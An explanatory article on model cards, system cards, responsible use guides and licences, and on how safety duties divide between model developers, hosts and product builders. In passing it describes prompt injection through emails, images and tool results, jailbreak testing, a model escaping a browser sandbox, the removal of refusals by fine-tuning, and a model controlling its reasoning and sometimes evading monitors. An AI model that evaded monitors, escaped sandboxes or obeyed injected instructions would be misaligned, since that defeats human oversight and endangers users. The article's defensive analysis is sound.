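# Voluntary safety documents for released AI models and the division of trust-and-safety duties

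## What documents come with a released AI model, and whom do they address?

A company that releases an AI model usually publishes documents with it. Some describe the model and its test results, some advise people who want to build products with it, and some list uses that the company forbids. These documents bear on trust and safety, the work of preventing, detecting and responding to harmful use and harmful content on a product or service. One organisation rarely does all of this work. The company that trains a model may have no contact with its users, and several other firms may stand between them. The company uses its release documents to state what it has done about safety and what it leaves to others.

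### From training to a finished product

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model from August 2025, is a convenient example because companies at both ends of the chain have written about it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful material out of the training text, especially hazardous biological knowledge. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours for training and taught the model to refuse a range of requests. OpenAI is the model developer, the organisation that trains and releases a model.

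OpenAI then let anyone download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. One source of such downloads is Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online repository of models. It is a hosting provider, a company that distributes or runs models trained by someone else. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) gives GitHub as an example of a site that shares model components, Civitai as one that runs models for its visitors, and Hugging Face as one that does both.

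ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, is a downstream developer, meaning a person or firm that adapts a released model or builds a product on it. In its own card for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ServiceNow reports that it uses the model without further training for automation and decision support in its customers' workflows. An office worker whose employer has bought the software is the end user, and may well never see anything OpenAI wrote.

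Real chains are more complicated. Srikumar and colleagues separate the firms that adapt models from those that build applications. They also include data suppliers, cloud companies and app stores, and warn that the steps need not happen in order. One company can fill several roles. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models and offers them to the public through its own website, so a user there deals directly with the model developer. Srikumar and colleagues think this kind of concentration may make accountability simpler but reduce outside visibility and make control more centralized.

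The terms these documents use for the parties involved can mislead readers. In Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), "developers" are the firms that build products on Meta's Llama models. Meta writes that they "are responsible for assessing risks associated with that use case", so a reader who takes "developers" to include Meta will get the division of duties backwards. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, calls the organisation that trains the model the "model provider" in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), a term close to the one in EU law.

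### The documents

Five kinds of document matter here.

| Document | Usual author | Main readers | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model developer, sometimes a downstream developer | Downstream developers, researchers, policymakers | Informs: intended uses, test results, limits and risks |
| System card | Developer of a hosted model | The same readers, plus customers | Informs: the model together with the filters, monitoring and product rules around it |
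| Responsible use guide | Model developer | Downstream developers | Advises on building safe products |
| Acceptable use policy (AUP) | Model developer | Everyone who uses the model | Forbids or restricts listed uses |
| Licence | Model developer | Anyone who downloads, changes or passes on the model | Grants rights, with or without conditions |

The model card is the oldest of the safety documents. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, that machine learning had no standard way of documenting a trained model, so people learned of a model's faults by running into them. One of their examples is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

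"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one or two pages for each released model. The card would name the model's maker, its intended uses and the uses outside its scope (an idea taken partly from warning labels on food and toys). It would also report test results separately for groups of people, for instance by age, sex or skin type, and close with ethical considerations and caveats. The paper includes sample cards for a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. The intended readers ranged from engineers choosing between models to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card "to pursue remedies". Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

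Model cards spread largely because Hugging Face, a model repository, adopted them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the platform built the card into its pages after Mitchell moved there from Google. Hugging Face's documentation page, *Model Cards*, describes the card as the README file in a model's repository. In *Model Card Guidebook*, Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell (2022) added an updated template and a tool for filling it in without programming.

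The original template fits today's models poorly. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it predates general-purpose AI and has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Developers have improvised long documents of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, runs to more than 200 pages.

*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed the "system card" as an overview of all the components in a machine-learning system and how they interact, since earlier formats mostly described a single model or dataset. Meta, their employer, presented the idea in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) as a way to help ordinary people understand recommendation and ranking. Developers of language models now use the term for documents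 about a model and the system around it. OpenAI explains that it called its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead because other people would build the model into many systems and make their own decisions about keeping those systems safe.

Responsible use guides contain advice. Meta issued one in July 2023 with Llama 2, a family of models it released for commercial use, and described its contents as "resources and best practices". Meta has since renamed it the Developer Use Guide, and on the page for the Llama 4 edition still only "recommends" following it.

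An acceptable use policy is stricter in tone. Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy, which lists prohibited uses. Anthropic's equivalent also sets requirements for some permitted uses that Anthropic considers high-risk.

The licence sets out what a recipient may legally do with the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, meaning a standard open-source licence that allows use for any purpose. It also published a separate usage policy. Other companies write their own terms, as Amazon did for Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German trade press article, describes those terms as fairly generous but not an open-source licence. A behavioural-use licence permits use of the model only if the recipient obeys certain restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example,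 prohibits certain illegal or harmful uses.

Chae and colleagues object to grouping all these documents under the word "transparency". They say a model card supplies information, an acceptable use policy sets norms and a licence creates legal terms, and none can replace another. The objection seems right. A developer can warn in a model card that its model handles medical questions badly, but the warning alone does not forbid a clinic from using the model or determine who is responsible for the result.

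These documents are "voluntary" in the sense that no law required developers to publish them when the practice arose. Hugging Face still tells people who upload models, in its tutorial *Building a model card*, that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Although the decision to publish is voluntary, a licence that a company chooses to attach may create terms that bind the reader. The EU and California now require some safety disclosures from the makers of the largest models, so the word no longer fits every developer.

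### Hosted and open-weight release

How much a model developer can do after release depends mainly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a partner, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever operates the machine running the model decides whether to filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, suspend access or update the model.

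Anthropic hosts Claude Fable 5 and published its *System Card* (2026) for the model on 9 June 2026. Two days later it revised the card, noting that the earlier text had described an initial version of one set of safeguards. On 12 June, all access to the model stopped after a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page where the software vendor Bike4Mind archives the card. Suspension was possible because customers had never held a copy of the model.

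OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss. It acknowledges in the model card that, after release, determined attackers could retrain the model to get around its refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached the same conclusion about open weights generally. A repository can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can pass them on, and the French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. A developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The Partnership on AI notes that the original developer will also, in effect, be unable to shut down systems that others have built on its weights.

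Whether anyone can monitor the use of an open-weight model depends on where it runs. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on one's own hardware, from managed hosting, where another organisation supplies and runs the infrastructure. Local use is hard or impossible to monitor. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor them and cut off their access, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can with their own customers, but the model's developer cannot.

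A model's size affects whether people run it themselves or rent access to it. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good personal computer has. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally would take at least eight data-centre chips costing about $200,000, even with the weights compressed. Ergo is larger still, at 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon (2026) advertises that users can run Ergo on their own hardware, but a hobbyist will probably have to rent access. NTIA notes that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work. The constraint weakens as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve.

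Hosting does not prevent misuse either. Users trick hosted models into answering forbidden requests, and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), which can make it refuse less often. The developer still has the chance to notice misuse and respond quickly.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Suppose a supermarket puts a shopping assistant on its website, and a customer asks it which cleaning products to mix to make a poisonous gas. The model may decline because its developer trained it to, which is a model-level safeguard. The supermarket may also run each message through a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text or images as allowed or harmful under a stated policy, and block the question before the assistant receives it. It may check the assistant's answer before the customer sees it, and close the accounts of people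 who keep trying. Protections like these, which someone adds around the model, are system-level safeguards.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of them in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. In tests on its own website, Anthropic also found that the safety instructions it gives the model before each conversation improved the handling of harmful requests. A firm that uses the same model through the API with different instructions may not get the same behaviour.

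In its 2023 guide, Meta argued against putting all the protection into the model, where every product would inherit it. It said that some measures applied early in development can harm the model's later performance and safety, and that some risks are easier to address once the product is known. Blocking all talk of poisons, for example, is reasonable for the supermarket but not for a toxicology department.

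The download of an open-weight model includes its model-level safeguards, but anyone with the skill to fine-tune the model can remove them. System-level safeguards stay on the developer's servers unless the developer releases them separately, as Meta does with Llama Guard, a safety classifier that product builders can install. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) explains that Meta has built some protections into Llama 3.1 and supplies others that product builders can add. OpenAI warns that businesses using gpt-oss may need extra safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models, which leaves a firm such as ServiceNow to decide what to filter, what to log and when to cut off a user.

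## What do responsible use guides ask downstream developers to do?

Responsible use guides advise downstream developers on what to filter, what to test and what to tell users. This section uses Meta's guide for Llama as its main example because Meta has revised it several times since July 2023 and supplies software for some of these tasks.

Meta divides the work into four stages: choosing a use case, training the model further, adding protections around it, and informing users and getting their feedback. The table splits these into six tasks.

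| Task | What Meta supplies or points to | How Meta words the request |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use case and content policy | A list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks | A risk assessment "can help" |
| Fine-tune | Training recipes and tips for instructing data labellers | "We recommend" it for a raw model |
| Test adversarially | Public benchmarks, including Meta's own for cybersecurity | Testers "should" be diverse, and testing regular |
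| Filter inputs and outputs | Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield | "May be appropriate" in 2023, "should deploy" by Llama 4 |
| Disclose to users | Model cards and system cards as patterns | "Should consider" |
| Collect reports | A form for harmful Llama output | "Should review" reports and samples |

Nearly all of what these guides ask of developers is advice, though some of it is worded more strongly. In the July 2024 edition of its guide, Meta writes that developers "must ensure" that a model fully supports any language they use it in, and that it expects them to add safeguards suited to any outside tools they connect. But Meta attaches no penalty to either request in the guide. It also tells firms to weigh its best practices against local law and their own risk procedures, so each firm decides whether to adopt them.

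### From a use case to a finished product

The early decisions concern the product more than the model. Meta suggests surveying or interviewing potential users and considering how the product could affect them and other people. The downstream developer then writes a content policy, which states what the product may and may not produce. A supermarket with a shopping assistant would have to decide whether the assistant may discuss medicines and whether children are likely to use it. The people who label training examples and the engineers who set up the filters later work from this policy.

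A strict policy can also block harmless questions, which Meta illustrates with scams. A model that refuses to explain how a Ponzi scheme works gives fraudsters no help, but if the builder makes it more cautious still, it may also refuse someone who asks how to avoid identity theft. Meta thinks avoiding this trade-off is "probably impossible" and leaves the balance to the builder. That seems reasonable, since the builder knows the audience, but two products built on the same Llama model can then treat the same question differently.

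Many builders can skip fine-tuning because Meta has already trained some versions of Llama for conversation. For those who start from the raw model, Meta describes several methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt. The builder trains a second model to predict these rankings, then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In another method, the builder places an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before hostile prompts, collects the resulting answers, and trains the model on them so that it learns to associate hostile prompts with safe replies.

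Meta warns developers against removing too much objectionable content from their training data, because a model that has seen too little unsafe content may not recognise it later. It puts more weight on data that represents the product's users, with enough examples in their languages.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make the model produce harmful output before other people do. Meta asks developers to use testers from a range of backgrounds, have subject experts judge the answers, and repeat the tests regularly. It concedes that human labelling is expensive, so classifiers may have to do some of the judging. A firm that has trained the model on personal data should also check whether an outsider could extract information about that data, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

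The crudest filter is a blocklist of phrases that the product must never output. Blocklists are easy to write but tend to block too much, since a sexual term may be appropriate in a medical answer. Classifiers filter by meaning instead, but are harder to build. Meta wants either kind of filter to cover every language used in the regions where the product is available, and suggests setting consequences for users who repeatedly break the rules. Besides Llama Guard, which checks for harmful content, Meta offers Prompt Guard to detect attempts to override a product's instructions and Code Shield to catch insecure code. Meta's *Llama Protections* page recommends checking everything that enters or leaves the model and adds that no single guardrail will prevent all risks.

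At the last stage, Meta asks developers to consider telling users about the system's risks and limits, and whether users' responses will help train it. It is firmer about impersonation, saying developers "should neither claim nor imply that an AI agent is human". Some of this overlaps with Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits presenting the model's output as human-made and requires disclosing known dangers to end users, so a developer who treats the guide as optional could break the policy without noticing.

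Users also need a way to report bad answers. Meta suggests a thumbs-down button, preferably with space for comments, and asks developers to track how often people complain and to read both the complaints and a sample of other outputs. The 2023 guide listed ways to report problems to Meta, including an email address for violations of the acceptable use policy. Meta depends on such reports because it cannot see how people use a downloaded model, as its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page confirms.

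### How Meta's guide has changed

The first edition came with few of Meta's own safety tools. Its resource list included Microsoft's content filters, a public list of rude words and benchmarks from Stanford University.

When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it added Llama Guard 2 and moved the content policy from the fine-tuning stage to the start of the process. This was sensible because a firm that uses a ready-made chat model without further training still needs a policy. Meta also changed its 2023 statement that builders using open models "will similarly need to ensure that their products are safe" to say that they "will have more power to ensure" it. The new wording makes a burden sound like a benefit, but Meta kept the sentence that makes builders responsible for assessing the risks of their use case.

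The July 2024 edition, for Llama 3.1, added sections on tools and languages and moved the guidance on computer code from an addendum into the main text. A model that can search the web may bring back harmful text or instructions planted by an attacker, so Meta recommends checking what a tool returns before the user sees it. Llama may also write fluently in a language for which Meta never tuned or tested its safety, and this fluency makes the language look supported. Meta allows developers to adapt Llama 3.1 to languages beyond the eight it officially supports, but makes them responsible for doing so safely.

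Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, could interpret images. Meta made developers responsible for filters that stop people from uploading illegal images. It also asked them to restrict questions about the identity or health of a person in a photograph when the user has no legal right to that information. Attackers can also put written instructions inside an image, which makes filtering harder than it is for text alone.

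The edition of Meta's *Developer Use Guide* issued with Llama 4 in 2025 adds advice on models that reason at length and on agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions. Meta's separate advice on agent security gives the example of an assistant that reads email from strangers, has access to private information and can act without asking. A stranger could email that assistant a hidden instruction to forward private files. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a developer should give an agent no more than two of these three abilities at once unless a person supervises it.

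Each new ability of the model has given developers more to do. Meta has supplied more tools over the same period, but people still do most of the work on some of the added tasks, such as testing in another language.

### Advice for the Muse models

Meta's newer Muse models include the hosted Muse Spark and the open-weight Muse Glimmer. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's developer site lists a single "Developer use guide", next to the Llama protection tools, and no separate guide for Muse.

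Meta's advice for Muse Glimmer is instead in its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. The company strongly recommends using the model only as part of a system with additional guardrails. It tells developers to run safety tests suited to their own applications and languages, and recommends that agents get a person's confirmation before doing anything irreversible. Meta does not intend the model for people under 18. Anyone who puts it into a product that minors may use is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to them.

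These few paragraphs cover many of the same topics as the guide but give far less detail on how to do the work. The card does not name a filter to install or explain how to write a content policy. Yet its test results suggest that guardrails matter. On Siren AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents, 28.4% of the attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded, compared with 25.6% for a Gemma model of similar size from Google and 40.3% for a Qwen model from Alibaba.

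Muse Glimmer also fits the staged approach badly because Meta designed it to run on a personal computer. Someone who installs it at home is both the downstream developer and the end user, so there is no one else to receive disclosures or file reports. Filtering is also harder because memory is limited. The more compressed version needs about 20 gigabytes with image input and an add-on that speeds up its answers, and Meta intends it for graphics cards with 24. Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion parameters, would need roughly another 6 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. A home user could drop the extras to make room, but probably few will give up speed to filter their own conversations.

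### Guides from Google and IBM

Google introduced its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit in February 2024 with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The advice follows much the same order as Meta's, from setting rules for the model's behaviour to training, evaluation and filters. Google also offers the Learning Interpretability Tool, which helps builders see which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, and SynthID Text, which puts a statistical watermark into generated text so that software can later identify it. Meta's guide mentions watermarks as one way to be open about a tool's contribution, but leaves builders to find their own. When it appeared in 2024, Google's text classifier, ShieldGemma, covered sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment, a narrower range than Llama Guard's.

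IBM publishes a responsible use guide for its Granite models and offers a classifier called Granite Guardian. The classifier checks for harmful content and also checks whether an answer is supported by the documents a product retrieved to write it. Many business products rely on retrieved documents, and a wrong answer about a refund or an insurance policy can hurt a customer without containing anything offensive. The hazard list Meta uses covers false statements only when they fall under a heading such as defamation or elections.

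### One message through two classifiers

Suppose a parent asks a supermarket's AI assistant how much paracetamol syrup to give a four-year-old. The supermarket has decided that the assistant may repeat the dose printed on the packet but must refer any further questions to a pharmacist.

The supermarket's software first passes the parent's message to the Llama Guard classifier. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page, the classifier outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories that the content violates. The supermarket's own code then processes the label and may block the message, return a prepared reply or let the assistant answer. If the assistant answers, the software can also send the draft through Llama Guard before the parent sees it.

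The categories come from the MLCommons list, which runs from violent crimes and child sexual exploitation to privacy, elections and sexual content. According to NVIDIA, Llama Guard 4 adds a fourteenth for attempts to abuse a tool that runs code. The closest match for the syrup question is "Specialized Advice", which includes medical advice. Llama Guard might well flag a draft that only repeats the packet, because the list doesn't separate reading out a label from giving advice, as the supermarket does. Ignoring that category would let the harmless answer through, along with dangerous ones about mixing medicines. The supermarket could instead retrain the classifier on its own examples, using Meta's code notebooks, but someone would first have to collect and label those examples.

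OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a classifier that applies a policy written by the developer instead of a set list of hazards. It comes in two sizes based on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and OpenAI developed it with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that supports free safety software. The supermarket writes its rule in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples of allowed and forbidden answers, and its software sends this policy to the classifier with the parent's question and the draft reply. The classifier works through the policy and returns a decision with its reasoning. It should pass a draft that repeats the printed dose and flag one that gives a dose the assistant calculated from the child's weight. If it flags a draft, an employee can read the reasoning to see which part of the rule it applied.

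A developer can then change the rule by editing a paragraph rather than training a model, which suits a firm with unusual products or few labelled examples. But generating the reasoning takes time and computing power, which matters when a customer is waiting. OpenAI has also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on complex risks. A large platform might therefore run a fast classifier on every message and send only the doubtful ones to gpt-oss-safeguard.

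A builder can install Llama Guard and get some protection without deciding what its product should allow. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the filter can be no better than the policy the builder writes, so the content policy that Meta recommends at the start becomes part of the product itself. A vague policy will produce erratic decisions, and a small firm may find it harder to write a good one than to download a ready-made list.

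### Can builders do what the guides ask?

In *Responsible Use* (2023), the Washington think tank New America criticised the first Llama 2 guide a few months after its release. It objected that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers", and that even well-intentioned ones might struggle to act responsibly. It called the guide frustratingly unspecific and wanted worked examples and clearer links to the technical documentation. However, it did not think Meta should take back the work of foreseeing abuse, testing for it and reducing it, which it called "a lot to ask" of builders but "not too much".

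Meta's later tools address much of the complaint about detail. In 2023, developers read that classifiers were better than blocklists but harder to develop. They can now download a classifier, follow a recipe to install it and start from a published list of hazards. The resource page for Meta's *Developer Use Guide* also includes practical instructions for labelling data, such as having two or three people review each example. Defaults may help inexperienced firms even more. The Llama 4 card reproduced on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page states that all of Meta's demonstration systems include the safeguards by default. A firm that builds from a demonstration gets the filters unless it removes them, but a firm that downloads only the weights does not get them.

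The complaint that small developers lack resources is harder to address with software. Llama 4 officially supports 12 languages for text, and a three-person company is unlikely to have people who can test for abuse in all of them. It will also struggle to recruit a varied red team and to keep someone reading user reports. *Trust and Safety at Meta*, a summary by the AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, repeats Meta's caution that Llama Guard 2 was a starting point rather than a universal solution. A small firm may be tempted to rely on it alone because it comes ready-made.

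New America's most useful suggestion was to make products narrower. Its example was a chatbot that helps students compare colleges. If the chatbot refuses everything outside higher education, its builders need not plan for someone asking for a chlorine gas recipe. New America thought Meta had neglected this defence, giving the choice of use case only one paragraph. The 2024 editions cover content policies in more detail but still do not work through such a product from start to finish. Llama Guard's standard categories do not help much either, since an off-topic question, such as one about car repair, can be safe. A classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard can enforce a topic limit from a short written policy, so a firm that cannot afford to train its own filter can still use this method.

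## What do model cards and system cards report?

Guides such as Meta's leave product builders to decide what to filter and test. Builders have to get much of the information for those decisions from the card that the model developer publishes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is a good example. Astra was then the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, and OpenAI hosts it, so the company had its own safeguards to describe.

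### The parts of the Astra card

Capability tests measure how well a model does useful work. Those in the card include HealthBench, a set of health questions. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the original tests, so a medical software firm that chose Astra based on the first figures would have had to reconsider its choice. A builder can use these scores to shortlist models, but should then try them on its own tasks.

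OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework, tie safeguards to levels of risk. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI takes this to mean that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes one of the tests behind the rating. Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to break out of the sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. It then ran commands on the machine itself.

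The rating helps builders predict what OpenAI will block, though few of them need to know how good a model is at breaking into browsers. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released model will review code for security but will not create exploits, and OpenAI plans to open more advanced work to trusted users in a programme called Daybreak. A security firm whose product confirms flaws by exploiting them would need that access. The rating is also a reason for all builders to limit the passwords and permissions they give an Astra agent.

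The refusal and misuse tests use difficult conversations modelled on real traffic. OpenAI picked cases that its existing models handled badly and ran the tests without system-level safeguards, so the error rates don't estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary use. OpenAI also measured how often Astra refuses harmless requests, which matters to anyone whose customers ask about medicines or crime.

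OpenAI ran separate tests in six categories for users under 18, this time with its teen protections switched on. Astra applies stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be a minor. The developer of a homework app would want to find out how the model gets that information through the API. Some of the other protections OpenAI lists, such as break reminders and parental controls, are ChatGPT features, so the app would probably need its own.

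Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of them and against automated attackers that adjust their approach after each reply. Astra passes the second test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of them would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. For a builder that lets users try as often as they like, this result matters more than the one for single prompts.

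People who build agents will care most about prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in what a model reads. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Out of 10,000 attacks like those in the test, about 21 would now succeed, down from 377. That may be good enough for an assistant that summarises news, but one that can make payments should still ask a person first, since attackers can send as many emails as they like.

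According to the card's safeguards section, OpenAI monitors every external use in which Astra operates tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its user's interests. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks high-risk, so a firm doing legitimate security work may find the model more cautious than the published tests suggest. The monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the card reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A builder that plans to supervise an agent by reading its reasoning should also check the agent's actions.

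OpenAI describes safeguards more exactly in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, its card for an image generator, which reports the share of rule-breaking images that each filter catches. One filter checks the prompt and another checks the finished image. The card also reports how much the prompt filter adds to the image filter. Suppose the image filter catches 90 of 100 bad images and the prompt filter catches 60, of which the image filter would have caught 55 anyway. The prompt filter then adds only five. A builder deciding whether a second filter is worth adding needs that last figure, and can use the same method to measure it for its own product.

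The Astra card also includes work by outside testers. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, worked with OpenAI on a further round of prompt-injection tests. These tests are more useful to a builder than another in-house test would be, although OpenAI still decided what to publish.

The card also covers the decision to release. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply. Campus Technology reports that in August OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. FOX Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* describes a staged launch, first to business customers with Daybreak access and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and through the API. A builder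 can learn from this part of the card which features OpenAI considers risky and so might restrict later at short notice.

OpenAI revised the card on three dates in its first month. It rewrote passages on alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its makers intend), removed a chart it found confusing, and added appendices on other products. Firms that rely on a card should keep a dated copy.

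### An open-weight card beside it

Meta's card for the open-weight Muse Glimmer covers some of the same ground.

| Subject | GPT-6 Astra, hosted | Muse Glimmer, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions aimed at agents | Success rates against OpenAI's own automated attacker, plus tests with Gray Swan | Success rates on Siren AgentDojo, with Gemma and Qwen models for comparison |
| Protection around the model | Monitoring, classifiers and stricter refusals for high-risk accounts | A strong recommendation that builders add guardrails |
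| Users under 18 | Test results in six categories | Meta does not intend the model for them, and builders who serve them must assess the risks |
| Irreversible actions by agents | Tests of destructive and unauthorised actions | Advice to ask a person for confirmation |

In three of the four rows, OpenAI reports a test or a safeguard, while Meta assigns the builder a task. Some of these differences, such as the lack of monitoring, follow from releasing the weights. But a developer that releases weights can still test how its model responds to teenagers.

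A card with little detail does less harm when the model is open-weight, because builders can download the exact file that Meta released and test it for as long as they like. Builders who use a hosted model depend on the developer to keep the model unchanged. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

Mitchell and colleagues meant a model card to fill a page or two, but recent cards are often much longer. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, written for the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards, or 21,600 per card. The system cards alone averaged 30,700. Astra's card has 28,000 words in the Free Systems online index, which would take nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

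OpenAI's cards have grown quickly, from about 125,000 characters in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) to about 248,000 in the Astra card, including the later appendices. The Astra card is less specific about training data, however. The GPT-5 card lists the sources as the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers. The matching section of the Astra card refers only to "diverse datasets", which gives a builder worried about copyright or privacy almost no information.

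### Why cards are hard to compare

Astra let through 0.21% of the hidden-instruction attacks in OpenAI's test, and Muse Glimmer let through 28.4% of those in Meta's. OpenAI's attacks came from its own automated attacker, which it also uses in training, while Meta used a different test with different tasks. Astra is probably the more resistant model, but because the tests differ, the roughly 135-fold difference between the rates doesn't measure how much more resistant it is. Meta's comparison of Muse Glimmer with a Gemma and a Qwen model is more useful because all three faced the same test.

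Campsie and colleagues found this problem throughout their collection. Some developers fill their cards with capability scores, while others give more space to safety tests or to the model's behaviour. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, one may have used a different version, a subset of the tasks, or a setting that lets the model reason for longer. They may also have used different scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A builder might then credit a model with a score that depends heavily on scaffolding the builder will not have.

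Cards from a single company are also hard to compare. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers generally should not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, test questions and graders change. Its jailbreak test, for example, became harder between GPT-5 and Astra. For GPT-5, OpenAI added known jailbreaks to requests from its refusal tests, and the reasoning version of the model gave safe answers at least 99.5% of the time. For Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts specifically to defeat GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than GPT-5, refused less often than Astra on those prompts, as OpenAI expected, because the prompts had been designed to beat earlier models. A reader who compared their scores with GPT-5's might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had become easier to jailbreak.

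By August 2025, recent OpenAI models scored almost perfectly on the company's standard test of forbidden requests, and OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the results. By the time of Astra, it had also retired two older prompt-injection tests. A test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them, but replacing it means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Developers could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for one release, as OpenAI did with refusals in the GPT-5 card.

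Campsie and colleagues tried to make the documents easier to use by condensing each one into something like a Pokémon trading card. Their index had grown to 28 cards, including those for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cards are useful for seeing what kinds of model exist and what their developers report, but less useful for choosing between models. Astra's card, for example, gives a capability rating of 99, a single number that hides the differences in versions, tools and settings that Campsie and colleagues complain about. They also point to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of single releases can be as long as a book. Most builders don't have time to read those and would be better served by a few tests that all developers run in the same way.

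### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

A card for a narrower tool can be much easier to use. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with a model card (OpenAI, 2026). Platforms usually look for such images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching cannot recognise a new image, so platforms also need classifiers. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls OpenAI's document the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST has a stake in the classifier, since its free review software, Coop, supported it from launch.

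Three measures of a classifier matter to a platform. Recall is the share of abusive images it flags, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless images it flags. OpenAI gives recall by race in the card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups.

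Suppose a platform receives a million images, and the classifier catches 85% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. That false-positive rate depends on the threshold, the score above which the platform treats an image as suspect. The table shows the results at four assumed levels of prevalence, the number of abusive images in the million.

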